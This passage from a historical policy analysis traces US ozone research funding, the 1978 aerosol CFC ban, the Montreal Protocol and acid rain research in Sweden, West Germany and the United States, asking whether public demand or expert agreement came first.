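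In January 1975 two White House bodies set up a task force on the stratosphere, but Congress acted before the task force's full report, which was due in July. The House gave final approval to NASA's annual authorisation bill on 9 June, the Senate did so on 10 June, and President Ford signed it on 19 June. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-39* (1975) gave NASA a mandate for a "comprehensive program of research, technology, and monitoring" of the upper atmosphere. The task force had published a summary of its findings a few days before Ford signed.

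White House papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *1975/06/19 HR4700 NASA Appropriations Authorization (1)* (1975) show how little the administration had wanted this part of the law. The Office of Management and Budget, citing NASA's view, told Ford that the new authority was "essentially redundant" because NASA and other agencies were already starting such a programme under the task force. It also disliked the precedent of expanding NASA's mission by law, but it recommended that Ford sign. Staff drafted a signing statement but finished it too late to issue. In it, Ford would have admitted that he "had not urged quick action by the Congress on this matter" and called the law a response to a "serious concern of our people".

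Accounts of the programme give several sums, which measure different things. US fiscal year 1976 ran from July 1975 to June 1976.

| Sum | What it covered | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million | Increase that Congress authorised over NASA's request for fiscal 1976 | About $40 million |
| $7.5 million | Separate appropriation for NASA's upper-atmosphere research in fiscal 1976, according to Lambright | About $42 million |
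| $14 million | Total for the programme in 1976, according to the unissued signing statement | About $79 million |
| $11.6 million | Budget of NASA's upper-atmosphere research office in fiscal 1977 | About $62 million |
| $115.5 million | Satellite development | About $650 million |

The White House staff who drafted the statement did not explain the $14 million. They probably added the $7 million increase to a similar amount already in NASA's request. The bill's conference report supports this reading, because it mentions upper-atmosphere money already in the request for the three months after fiscal 1976. The $7.5 million in Lambright's account would then be the part Congress appropriated as a separate item. An authorisation sets a ceiling, and Congress provides the money in a later appropriation, so the two amounts need not match.

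Lambright lists the satellite money in addition to the research budget. NASA must have already planned most of this spending, rather than adding it in response to the spray-can dispute, because Congress raised NASA's total authorisation for the year by only $23.3 million.

Lambright does not say how much NASA spent on ozone research before 1975, so the tenfold test cannot be applied. If NASA had already requested about $7 million, Congress may have only doubled NASA's planned spending. But the programme still counts as a large research budget from fiscal 1976 because it had a name, a mandate with no end date and its own appropriation.

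The public's part in this decision is less clear than it appears from the dates. NASA had begun studying chlorine because of the Shuttle, and its officials wanted a lasting role in atmospheric research. The spray-can dispute gave Congress a reason to act quickly, but an organised programme was already in place to use the money, as Kingdon's theory predicts. A scientific paper and the publicity around it, rather than a disaster, served as the focusing event.

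### Why research was easier to agree on than regulation

Lambright argues that it was much easier to reach bipartisan agreement on research than on regulation. Environmentalists wanted early controls but had no reason to oppose research. The Ford administration and the CFC industry, which he values at $8 billion (more than $45 billion in 2025 dollars), wanted regulators to wait for results. All of them could support a research programme without settling whether the hypothesis was right.

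Uncertainty therefore strengthened the case for research but gave opponents of regulation their best argument. Andersen and colleagues describe companies lobbying against research, which suggests that agreement on it was less complete than Moss claimed, although the lobbying did not stop the funding.

NASA could start research under existing law, but regulators needed new powers to cover every use of sprays. In June 1975 the Justice Department reviewed existing laws for the task force and found that the FDA could regulate sprays containing foods, drugs and cosmetics, the EPA could regulate pesticide sprays, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) could regulate most other household sprays. No agency had authority over commercial, industrial or automotive sprays.

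The task force called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern" but did not recommend immediate controls. It advised agencies to begin writing rules if the National Academy of Sciences, an independent body that advises the government, confirmed the task force's assessment.

### The Academy reports of 1976

In September 1976 the Academy reported that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and affect the ozone layer. It estimated that continued releases would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone. It also recommended that regulators wait up to two years, because measurements already under way might narrow the uncertainties.

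These reports nearly amount to expert agreement, because they came from a recognised scientific body and identified both the cause and the direction of the harm. The first of three reasons against that reading is how quickly the science was changing. The discovery that chlorine nitrate could hold chlorine in a less reactive form had delayed the reports. In 1977 researchers found that they had badly misjudged the speed of a reaction involving nitric oxide. The correction made chlorine look much more destructive and nitrogen oxides less so, which weakened the original case against the airliner. A NASA workshop that year raised the estimate of eventual ozone loss from CFCs to between 10.8 and 16.5 per cent. In December 1977 the Academy wrote that "major upheavals" had dominated recent work on stratospheric chemistry.

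The second is that the American Chemical Society, the main professional body for chemists, objected to the proposed ban. It accepted that the problem was a cause for concern, but called a regulation based on an "unverified scientific projection" a dangerous precedent. The third is that the FDA itself admitted that, because of unknown processes, the loss might be smaller than estimated, or conceivably that there might be none. By 1976, scientists seem to have reached partial agreement rather than a settled assessment.

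The boycott began at least a year before the Academy's reports, and the research law came 15 months before them, so both preceded expert agreement even if that agreement dates to 1976. Specialists had also been unsure whether chlorine was destroying ozone in the real atmosphere at all, not just how much. The boycott is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the public will not demand action until experts agree. The ban is weaker evidence because it came 18 months after the reports, and whether it preceded expert agreement depends on how one reads them.

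### The 1977 legal trigger

In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 7 August 1977, Congress required the head of the EPA to regulate any substance that in his judgement "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", especially its ozone, if the effect "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

The EPA had a legal duty to act once harm could reasonably be expected, even without proof that ozone was disappearing. The words "in his judgement" still left the head of the EPA some discretion over whether the evidence was strong enough. The Natural Resources Defense Council later sued to enforce the duty.

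Members of Congress had introduced nearly the same wording in 1975, more than a year before the Academy reported. Those bills failed in House-Senate conference because of disputes unrelated to ozone. Pielke and Betsill consider this clause more important than NASA's research mandate because it linked future findings to a decision. They criticise Lambright for giving NASA's managers too much credit and overlooking the law that made their results matter. The 1975 mandate required NASA to give its results to regulators but did not require the regulators to act on them.

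The amendments also required NASA to report to Congress on ozone every two years. Together with the trigger, this meant new evidence would keep reaching an agency that had a duty to respond to it.

### The aerosol ban

The FDA and the EPA, not Congress, banned the sprays with rules they issued on 17 March 1978 (Federal Register, 1993). Lambright, however, writes that Congress banned them that year. Pielke and Betsill date the ban to December 1978 and attribute it mainly to the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress had passed in October 1976.

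The FDA acted under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the EPA under the Toxic Substances Control Act, so neither relied on the new trigger. The CPSC had granted petitions to act on the gases but left the rule-making to the EPA, whose new powers covered the remaining sprays.

The ban took effect in stages. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on 15 October 1978 and stop filling cans with them on 15 December. Interstate shipments ended on 15 April 1979, and shops could sell what they already had. Histories give different dates for the ban mostly because they refer to different stages.

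In its spray-can rule, the FDA answered its critics. One argued that thinner ozone would let more ultraviolet light deeper into the stratosphere, where it would create replacement ozone. The FDA replied that the models already included this effect and still predicted a net loss. Others pointed to satellite readings that showed four times as much ozone at 50 kilometres as the models predicted. The FDA called this an apparent conflict that more measurements would resolve. It added that the discrepancy hardly affected the estimates of total loss, because so little ozone lies above that height.

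Several critics asked for a delay of six months to three years. The FDA refused because nobody could say when the remaining questions would be settled, and because it did not have to wait for injuries before acting. It also pointed out that the December deadline fell after the two years the Academy had recommended.

Cheap substitutes made the decision easier. When it announced the proposed rules in May 1977, the CPSC reported an EPA estimate that the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years (about $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion in 2025 dollars). Consumers might save $58 million to $240 million a year (about $310 million to $1.3 billion). The agencies exempted uses they considered essential, such as asthma inhalers.

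The agencies expected the ban to remove about 60 per cent of American CFC emissions. Most of the rest came from refrigerators, air conditioners and other uses where CFCs were harder to replace. The agencies had planned to propose rules for these uses in 1978, but that October the EPA still had not decided whether they needed controls and expected to decide in 1979.

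## Ozone, 1979–1992: assessments, the Antarctic hole and the Montreal Protocol

After CFC sprays had left American shops, the public took little interest in the gases' remaining uses in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In October 1980 the EPA announced that it considered CFCs a danger and called for an immediate freeze on production. A month later Ronald Reagan won the presidential election. Anne Gorsuch, whom he chose to run the EPA, had little enthusiasm for further regulation, and the agency did not impose the freeze.

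### Steady money and fading attention

Newspapers had largely dropped the subject. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, citing the official United Nations history, counts about 20 stories in the *New York Times* in 1982. In every other year from 1977 to 1985, ten leading newspapers together published fewer than 20. Lambright describes environmental groups as also passive, satisfied with their victory over spray cans.

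Research funding did not fall anyway. The Reagan administration opposed new rules but considered basic research a proper job for government. NASA's upper-atmosphere programme received $20 million to $30 million a year (roughly $65 million to $100 million in 2025 dollars), not counting satellites. After inflation, that was at least as much as in 1977. In 1984 the administration also approved a dedicated research satellite, planned by NASA since 1978, that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Downs's cycle ends in much the same way, as programmes created in response to alarm continue after it fades.

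New findings did little to revive concern. In 1981 Donald Heath, who worked on NASA's satellite data, told the EPA he saw a 1 per cent loss of ozone worldwide. Officials called this "mildly suggestive", and he let the matter drop. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences suggested the threat was somewhat smaller than scientists had thought. According to Pielke and Betsill, this helped two members of Congress who wanted to remove the EPA's duty to regulate from the 1977 Clean Air Act Amendments, though other senators stopped them.

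Christie (2009), in *The scientific consensus*, describes the same decline among scientists. Many took the warning very seriously at first but became less concerned when ozone levels showed no clear change and the models predicted smaller losses. Specialists kept working on the problem, but agreement was weaker in the early 1980s than in 1976.

### One assessment instead of several

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist, took charge of NASA's programme in 1980. NASA already had to report to Congress on ozone every two years. The Academy, the British government, the European Commission and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) were also publishing their own reviews. Watson thought that policymakers "spent more time looking at the differences between" the reviews than at what they had in common.

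In 1982 he persuaded two other American agencies and the World Meteorological Organization to sponsor a joint assessment with NASA. For the next one he added UNEP, the European Commission and West Germany's research ministry. About 150 scientists from 11 countries took part, according to *Introduction and Science Summary* by Watson, Brasseur and colleagues. They held more than 30 small meetings between November 1984 and May 1985 to draft the chapters, and reviewers spent a week in July criticising the drafts at Les Diablerets in Switzerland. The assessment came out in three volumes in early 1986.

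Watson's motives were partly diplomatic. He wanted to stop governments from dismissing the results as American research. According to the political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Lambright quotes, he also invited some scientists who had little to contribute, hoping to stir interest in their home countries. A long list of contributors is therefore weaker evidence of independent agreement than it appears. But in 1984 Watson sided with industry in asking governments to delay further bans until more results were in, so he was not simply campaigning for controls.

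### The lawsuit, the Vienna Convention and the hole

In May 1983 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which had backed the spray-can boycott, warned the EPA that it would sue. The NRDC argued that the 1977 law obliged the agency to regulate CFCs because the agency's own 1980 notice had described them as a danger.

EPA officials considered withdrawing the notice, but some of the agency's scientists objected. A court could also have reviewed the withdrawal and demanded evidence that CFCs would not endanger health, and nobody had such evidence. Scientific uncertainty is usually an argument against regulating an industry, but here it made it hard for the EPA to reverse its earlier finding. The agency abandoned the withdrawal in September 1983 but still did not regulate, and the NRDC sued in November 1984. Lee Thomas, who took over the EPA early in 1985, soon agreed to consider a settlement.

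Representatives of about twenty countries had already met in Stockholm in January 1982 to discuss a treaty. In March 1985, twenty-one nations adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They recognised ozone depletion as a problem and promised to cooperate on research, but set no limits on CFCs.

Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone above Halley Bay in Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s in October, early in the southern spring. Levels recovered later in the season each year. No model had predicted anything like this. Farman suspected CFCs, with the unusual Antarctic weather contributing.

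NASA's satellites had recorded the same losses. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the US Senate that computers had rejected the readings as impossibly low. Lambright instead says that NASA scientists knew of the odd readings but suspected a fault in the instruments. Once they accepted the data, they released colour images of a hole as large as the continental United States, and television news showed the images repeatedly. They gave the ozone issue its first visible focusing event, about eleven years after the chemists' warning.

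The NRDC and the EPA settled in December 1985. The EPA promised more research, a series of workshops, and support for the Vienna Convention.

### Two expeditions and a treaty

In early 1986 negotiators had good reason to want a forecast. UNEP's *Executive Summary of the Assessment of Ozone Layer Modification* (1986) reported that output of the two main CFCs had grown by more than 7 per cent in 1984, to about its 1977 level. Models predicted a global ozone loss of less than 3 per cent over 70 years if releases grew by less than 1.5 per cent a year. If production instead doubled every 25 years, they predicted a 10 per cent loss, which would then accelerate.

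The UNEP committee was much less sure about the present. It found no significant trend in total ozone worldwide and said that nobody had established the cause of the Antarctic loss. The chemical industry's research panel also found trends statistically indistinguishable from zero in a paper it wrote for the committee.

Some scientists thought chlorine was destroying the ozone, while others thought changes in the weather had caused the hole. In August 1986 a team of 13 led by Susan Solomon, of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), went to Antarctica to find out. Before leaving Antarctica, Solomon told reporters that the team suspected "a chemical process" was fundamentally responsible. Many scientists who favoured a meteorological explanation thought this premature, and critics set out their objections in a journal that November.

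Treaty talks resumed in Geneva in December 1986. The European Community was the main opponent of controls, and its position relied heavily on its chemical companies. Benedick, who led the American delegation, recalled finding an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

The Reagan administration was divided. Thomas wanted to eliminate 95 per cent of CFC production, while the president's science adviser wanted to wait for better evidence. In May 1987 the press quoted the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, as suggesting that people could protect themselves with hats, sunglasses and suntan lotion. Environmentalists wore all three to press conferences. Reagan then backed a compromise, a 50 per cent cut by 2000.

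Meanwhile Watson was organising a second expedition, which cost $10 million (about $28 million in 2025 dollars) and began in August 1987. Its main advantage was a converted spy plane that could fly through the depleted layer at about 13 miles. The plane carried an instrument for measuring chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine destroys ozone. The expedition found less ozone where there was more chlorine monoxide, which was direct evidence that nobody had when the boycott began.

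Watson flew to Montreal in September with preliminary results. In the Montreal Protocol, negotiators there agreed to halve CFC production by 2000 and to revise the target if the evidence changed. According to the Ozone Trends Panel, more than 20 nations signed it; Lambright's figure of 43 probably includes countries that signed later. The expedition's leaders did not announce their findings until about two weeks after the signing.

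When the EPA proposed rules to carry out the Montreal Protocol in December 1987, it still did not rely on the Antarctic ozone hole as evidence. It wrote that it had "de facto assumed" that CFCs were not responsible for the hole.

### The Ozone Trends Panel

The remaining dispute was over whether ozone was declining outside Antarctica. In 1987 Heath told Congress that satellite data showed a worldwide loss of 4 per cent in seven years, but Watson told Congress that the evidence did not support this. In January 1988, *Global Trends in Total Ozone* (Bowman 1988) also reported global losses from satellite data, of about twice the estimated uncertainty.

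NASA and four other bodies had set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986 to settle such questions. More than 100 scientists reanalysed nearly all the measurements instead of just reviewing published papers. They found that the earlier satellite estimates of ozone loss were too high, because a plate in the two instruments had degraded and researchers had corrected for it wrongly. But ground stations also showed a loss. After the scientists allowed for natural cycles, they found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent from 1969 to 1986. The winter losses were larger, at 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, and on average exceeded the models' predictions.

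The panel announced its results in March 1988. It thought the northern loss might be due "wholly, or in part" to CFCs and other gases. It was much firmer about Antarctica, finding that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the ozone hole.

| Date | Past loss outside Antarctica | Future loss | Cause of the Antarctic hole |
|---|---|---|---|
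| November 1984 to March 1985: lawsuit and Vienna Convention | None established | Expected from models, but less than in the late 1970s | Hole not yet reported |
| February 1986: UNEP summary | No significant trend in total ozone | Under 3 per cent or about 10 per cent in 70 years, depending on growth in CFCs | Not established |
| September 1987: Montreal Protocol | Disputed | Expected, but models could not explain the hole | Chlorine increasingly likely; final results not ready |
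| March 1988: Ozone Trends Panel | 1.7–3.0 per cent in the north, at least partly natural causes not excluded | Probably worse than models predicted | Mainly man-made chlorine |

Industry reacted at once. Early that March, the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had refused a request from three senators to stop making them. Three weeks later the company reversed its position and said it would end production as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. By the end of the year, Bruce Karrh, a DuPont vice-president, had named asbestos and stratospheric ozone as early warnings that proved correct, in a set of essays on environmental priorities by Berle and Karrh (1988) and others.

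Governments also went further. In early 1989 the European Community, formerly the main opponent, decided to phase out the gases by the end of the century, and in 1990 the parties to the protocol agreed in London to replace the 50 per cent cut with a phase-out. The 1991 assessment reported continuing ozone losses, with northern losses in the 1980s above the average since 1970 and a hole as deep as that of 1987. By 1992 more than 100 countries had ratified the protocol.

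### Did agreement produce the treaty?

Benedick told the Senate that international scientific consensus was "essential" to the treaty. In the same testimony he said that the case for controls had rested on unproven theories, that thirty years of measurements had shown no meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and that most scientists had considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly. These statements are compatible if by consensus he meant shared data and analysis, including a forecast, rather than proof that CFCs had already done harm. Negotiators had such shared data and analysis from early 1986.

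Haas credits a narrower group, a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, which draws on more than 35 interviews, he argues that this network shaped the rules, chiefly by influencing the American government and DuPont. Watson and his NOAA colleague Daniel Albritton had this kind of access, advising the American delegation while running the research. Haas's account fits less well before 1985, when Watson himself wanted to postpone new bans. DuPont decided to leave the business six months after the treaty, so its decision helps to explain the phase-out but not the original 50 per cent cut.

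Grundmann thinks that Haas and Benedick give scientific unity too much credit. *Ozone and climate* (Grundmann 2006) contrasts the ambitious ozone rules that governments agreed under uncertainty with much weaker climate agreements based on a large consensus. He later pointed out that the Trends Panel published its findings only after the Montreal Protocol, though he considers it perhaps the most important source of information on long-term depletion. He puts more weight on commercial interests. American producers complained that the spray-can ban had given European rivals an unfair advantage, and from 1986 they began to reconsider their opposition to international controls.

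He is right about the order, and the EPA's December 1987 assumption supports him. But he underrates the 1986 joint assessment, whose forecasts already identified the cause and direction of a future harm. He also slightly overstates his case if he means that the Trends Panel left the cause entirely open, because the panel settled the main cause of the hole.

Pielke and Betsill see the 1977 law as the decisive step. The NRDC sued six months before anyone outside a small circle had heard of the hole, and Thomas was open to a settlement before Farman's paper appeared. They infer that the lawsuit, not the hole, brought the EPA back into the issue. This is convincing for the agency's first moves in early 1985 but less so for the treaty, because the final settlement came seven months after Farman's paper and American diplomats had been attending UNEP's meetings for years. A law that applied only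 to the United States also cannot explain why European governments accepted a 50 per cent cut. Pielke and Betsill concede that nobody knows what would have happened without the law.

The availability of substitutes is another possible explanation for action without agreement. Dialogue Earth argues that DuPont had identified a leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, so regulation threatened the company less than it seemed to. Edward Parson, a legal scholar who wrote a detailed history of ozone policy in 2003, disputes this. In his account, the large producers abandoned their research on substitutes around 1980 and made the main breakthroughs only from 1988 onward. He argues that American companies accepted the idea of a limited freeze in August 1986 because of scientific evidence of the risk. This fits the timing of the joint assessment, which had come out that year.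 However, Solomon's team had not yet reported, so the companies cannot have been responding to agreement about the hole.

Much of this dispute depends on what the experts had to agree about. They agreed on a forecast of ozone loss in early 1986, about a year and a half before the treaty, but did not agree that CFCs had already destroyed ozone until March 1988, six months after it. The forecast is the better test for a treaty meant to prevent future harm, so Montreal is not a clear case of governments acting before experts agreed. But the boycott and NASA's research programme came at least ten years before either agreement. The firmer agreement of 1988 also seems to have mattered, because the move from halving CFC production to ending it began within weeks of the Trends Panel's announcement.

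### A poll after the treaty

Dialogue Earth uses an opinion poll to argue that the public had little to do with this. In December 1987 and January 1988, ozone depletion ranked only fourteenth on a list of 28 environmental problems. The poll appears to be the national Roper survey described in Kasperson's *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness*, which gives the same dates and number of hazards. In that survey, 47 per cent of Americans considered the destruction of the ozone layer very serious, compared with 36 per cent for acid rain and 33 per cent for the greenhouse effect.

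The rank makes concern about ozone look weaker than the percentage does. Nearly half the public gave the most worried answer about ozone, but it ranked no higher than fourteenth because even more people were very worried about problems such as toxic waste, nuclear accidents and polluted water. Concern had probably risen, since ozone did not make the list of answers when pollsters asked Americans between 1983 and 1985 to name environmental problems in their own words. That comparison is rough, because people recognise many more problems when shown a list than they think of unprompted.

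Many respondents also answered "don't know" to questions about such problems. In the *EPA Journal* issue that carried Karrh's essay, a woman from Niagara Falls said aerosols should be banned where alternatives existed, apparently unaware that the government had banned most CFC sprays ten years earlier. Gallup (2000) dates the peak of American concern about the environment to 1989, after the treaty. It attributes the peak mainly to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and lists ozone depletion among the other causes.

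The Roper poll is evidence against the idea that overwhelming public demand forced governments to sign the treaty in 1987. It does not outweigh the boycott, because it cannot show what the public wanted in 1974 and 1975. Interviewers asked people how serious they thought a problem was, and they asked thirteen years after consumers had started to give up spray cans, when the treaty was already signed.

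## Acid rain, 1967–1990: public alarm and large research programmes in Europe and the United States

In 1986 and 1987, American agencies spent about $85 million a year on acid rain research, roughly three times what NASA spent on its upper-atmosphere programme, excluding satellites. NASA's managers took their results directly to the ozone negotiators, but the final report on acid rain came too late for the law it was supposed to inform. In West Germany, fear that forests were dying led to research money and pollution controls within about two years, although specialists never agreed on what was wrong with the trees.

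### How pollution acidifies distant lakes

Chemists measure acidity on the pH scale, on which 7 is neutral and each step down means a tenfold rise in acidity. Even unpolluted rain is slightly acidic. Kulp's *Acid Rain* puts its natural average over temperate forests at about pH 5.0. By the late 1980s, rain in the worst-polluted part of Pennsylvania averaged 4.2, about six times as acidic.

Most of the extra acid comes from sulphur dioxide (SO₂), which coal-burning power stations and metal smelters release. In clouds it reacts with hydrogen peroxide to form sulphuric acid:

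SO₂ + H₂O₂ → H₂SO₄

Nitrogen oxides, mainly from vehicles and power stations, form nitric acid. Wind can carry the pollution hundreds of miles, often across borders, before the acid comes down in rain, snow and fog or as dry gas and particles.

The damage then depends on the ground. Limestone and some other minerals neutralise acid, so a lake fed through deep, limy soil can stay alkaline under very acidic rain. Thin soil over granite neutralises much less. Acid water washes calcium and magnesium out of the soil. As these run low, more acid reaches the lake, along with dissolved aluminium that damages fish gills. Few fish species can maintain a population below pH 5.0.

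Kulp compared two neighbouring lakes in the Adirondack Mountains of New York. Rain on both averaged pH 4.3, but the lakes were close to opposite extremes of acidity because the land around them differed. Researchers therefore could not use rainfall alone to work out how many lakes were acidic, and this problem later divided American and Canadian scientists.

### A warning in a Swedish newspaper

Svante Odén, a Swedish soil scientist, announced his findings in the Stockholm newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* on 24 October 1967, six days before he discussed them at a scientific seminar. He argued that rising sulphur dioxide emissions were making Europe's rain more acidic and that the acid was reaching Swedish rivers. His full report, *Nederbördens och luftens försurning* (1968), drew on about 15 years of measurements from a European network of stations. He had also compared his data with those of a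 fisheries inspector, Ulf Lunden. According to the encyclopedia entry *Odén, Svante N. F.(1924-1986)*, he feared that Sweden could lose its fish and that crop yields would fall.

The European Environment Agency describes his claims as sweeping, but IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute's *Acid Rain* (2018) credits the article with putting the subject on the public and political agenda. In the year the article appeared, according to *Sweden* (2000), the country's new environmental protection agency proposed limiting the sulphur in fuel oil to 2.5 per cent. Sweden presented acid rain as its case study at the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm in 1972.

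Other countries wanted to know how much of the acid came from abroad. In 1972 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich industrial countries, began a joint study. According to NILU, the Norwegian institute that coordinated the measurements, 76 stations in 11 countries had supplied daily data by 1975. The OECD concluded in 1977 that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every participating country. Meanwhile, Norway was running its own project on forests and fish. Participants at a 1976 conference in Telemark, which closed the project's first phase, agreed unanimously that acid rain and fish deaths were connected.

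European specialists thus reached agreement about lakes in 1976 or 1977, nine or ten years after Odén's article, and Swedish politicians had already acted by then. It is harder to establish whether ordinary Swedes demanded action, because the evidence for the early years comes from newspapers and government plans rather than polls.

In North America the key measurements came from Hubbard Brook, an experimental forest in New Hampshire where Gene Likens, Herbert Bormann and their colleagues had sampled rain since 1963. In 1974 Likens and Bormann reported in *Science* that rain in most of the north-eastern United States was acidic, averaging about pH 4. Janetos, in *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*, attributes much of the later agreement about lakes to long records like Hubbard Brook's. Johnson, in *Confronting Acid Rain*, recalls that only a handful of North American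 scientists knew of the threat in 1970, but "acid rain" was a household term by the end of the decade.

### The German forest scare

In the 1970s, foresters in West Germany reported that silver firs, and later spruces, were losing their needles far from any smelter. The soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich, who had found strongly acidic soils in the Solling hills in central Germany, proposed that acid from distant chimneys was harming trees through their roots. Experts already knew that concentrated sulphur dioxide killed trees near its source, but damage across whole regions, in many species at once, seemed new.

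West German officials took up the problem of forest damage before most of the public did. *Umweltpolitik und Unsicherheit* (von Detten, 2010) describes a meeting in Bonn in July 1981 at which the agriculture ministry asked 15 experts how far the damage extended and what was causing it, and they could answer neither question. That autumn the news magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a series on *Waldsterben*, or "forest death", which most histories treat as the beginning of the public alarm. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* had reported foresters' worries two years earlier without comparable effect.

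In *The air pollution/forest decline connection*, Kandler recounts predictions that foresters would have to fell affected spruces and pines within three years, and that the spruces and firs of the Black Forest would die within ten. In 1983 the national forestry board forecast that dying trees would add 10 million cubic metres of timber the next year, about a fifth of the usual harvest.

In November 1982 a group of 40 experts and officials estimated that 7.7 per cent of the country's forest was damaged. They named air pollution as a major cause but admitted they could not prove it. The same month, 132 forest specialists appealed to the government to act without waiting for a complete chain of evidence. The government's environmental advisory council treated the cause as an open question in 1983. Researchers also disagreed about whether thin crowns meant that trees were ill, and commentators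 eventually counted 167 hypotheses about the cause.

Protest spread across parties and generations. According to von Detten, it did not divide left and right in the usual way, because almost everyone both wanted to save the forest and drove a car or used electricity. The Greens entered the federal parliament in March 1983, although many of their voters cared at least as much about nuclear missiles as about the forest.

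In September 1983 the federal government adopted "Save the Forest", a programme that combined stricter limits on power stations with help for damaged woodland and money for research. The government later added unleaded petrol and catalytic converters for cars. Between 1982 and 1995, public bodies spent 465 million Deutschmarks on about 850 research projects on forest damage. If spending was even across those years, the total was roughly $640 million in 2025 dollars, or $45 million a year. Von Detten gives no figure for earlier spending, so the tenfold test can't be applied, but a named programme with this much funding is close to a large research budget.

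The official surveys seemed at first to confirm the worst fears. Botany online reproduces the share of forest that the government classed as damaged:

| Year | All species | Spruce | Beech | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 8% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| 1983 | 34% | 41% | 26% | 15% |
| 1984 | 50% | 51% | 50% | 43% |
| 1986 | 53% | 54% | 60% | 60% |

Much of the early rise came from changes in method. The first two surveys were provisional, and trained surveyors across the country began following one standard procedure, comparing trees with colour photographs, only in 1984. They counted a tree as slightly damaged once it had lost more than 10 per cent of its foliage, which can happen in a dry summer. The share of trees missing more than a quarter of their foliage then moved between 18 and 30 per cent for over twenty years, with no clear trend. Nobody had made comparable surveys before the scare,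 but Kandler points out that in 1924 a Bavarian forester judged 21 to 51 per cent of the forest in various districts endangered or incurably diseased.

The general dieback did not happen. Kandler reports no rise in tree deaths between 1984 and 1992, and inventories in several southern states showed forests growing faster than before. He also cites a study of 7,016 survey sites that found no link between damage and sulphur or nitrogen pollution. Most of the surveys he used measured tree crowns, which reveal little about slow changes in the soil. Still, his evidence against the predictions of rapid death is strong. Emission controls that began in 1983 could hardly have saved trees that were predicted to need felling within three years.

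Without the controls, pollution might nevertheless have harmed the forests more slowly. In *The state of research on forest decline*, Wulf and Butin (1987) still considered air pollutants the only scientifically plausible explanation proposed. Nobody disputes that sulphur dioxide killed conifers along the ridge of the Ore Mountains, on the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Von Detten found that nearly thirty years later, forest scientists still disagreed about whether cleaner air had saved the forests or the forests had never been in danger.

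This is a clear counterexample to the strict claim that the public will not ask for spending while experts are divided. Specialists disagreed about whether the harm existed and what caused it, and they never settled the matter. But most readers probably did not know this. The scientists journalists quoted most often, such as Ulrich and the Munich botanist Peter Schütt, openly called for cuts in pollution, and even colleagues who doubted their explanation often supported the cuts as a precaution. The public may have needed to hear confident experts, even if those experts did not represent a settled view.

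### The American programme begins

People in the north-eastern United States were worried about acid rain by the end of the 1970s, according to Pielke and Betsill. In 1978 Congress asked for talks with Canada about air pollution, partly because of a planned coal-fired power station in Ontario, near a wilderness area in Minnesota. That year the White House Council on Environmental Quality also asked for a research proposal. President Jimmy Carter recommended a ten-year programme in August 1979, and Congress created it in the Acid Precipitation Act of June 1980.

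The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) had to study the causes and effects of acid rain and recommend what to do about it. Five agencies paid for nearly all of the program, with the EPA providing about 60 per cent. *Acid Rain* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), gives the spending by fiscal year. Fiscal 1982, for example, ran from October 1981 to September 1982.

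| Fiscal year | Spending | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $17.4 million | About $58 million |
| 1983 | $22.3 million | About $72 million |
| 1984 | $28.7 million | About $89 million |
| 1985 | $64.9 million | About $194 million |
| 1986 | $85.0 million | About $250 million |
| 1987 | $85.7 million | About $243 million |

Riordan's *Acid Deposition* dates the $17.4 million to 1983, but GAO's breakdown by agency places it in fiscal 1982. By the end of the decade the programme had cost about half a billion dollars, or around $1.4 billion in 2025 dollars.

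After inflation, annual spending rose a little more than fourfold between 1982 and 1986. The increase would pass the tenfold test only if the government had spent less than about $6 million a year on acid rain at the end of the 1970s. NAPAP had a name and a ten-year mandate in law, but its money came through the budgets of separate agencies, so it had its own appropriation in practice more than formally. The law dates from 1980, but the big increase in spending came only in fiscal 1985.

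### What scientists agreed on by 1983

In August 1980 the United States and Canada signed a memorandum of intent to negotiate a treaty on air pollution and set up joint groups of scientists to prepare for the negotiations. Riordan, an EPA official, helped write the joint report on the effects of acid rain and managed part of the American research. His account is detailed but, given his role, presents the American scientists' reasoning sympathetically.

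| Question | Position of the two sides by 1983 |
|---|---|
| Had acid from the air acidified some lakes? | Agreed: a few hundred in the United States and about 100 in Canada |
| How many lakes were acidic in total? | Disputed |
| How much sulphate could fall without harming most lakes? | Disputed |
| Had acid rain damaged forests, crops or building materials? | Agreed that too little was known |

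The Canadians wanted to estimate the total by applying the results from the lakes they had studied to the region's other lakes, since the rocks and soils were broadly similar. The Americans objected that researchers had concentrated on places with known problems. They also suspected that nearby smelters had affected many of the lakes, and knew that soils could vary widely within a region.

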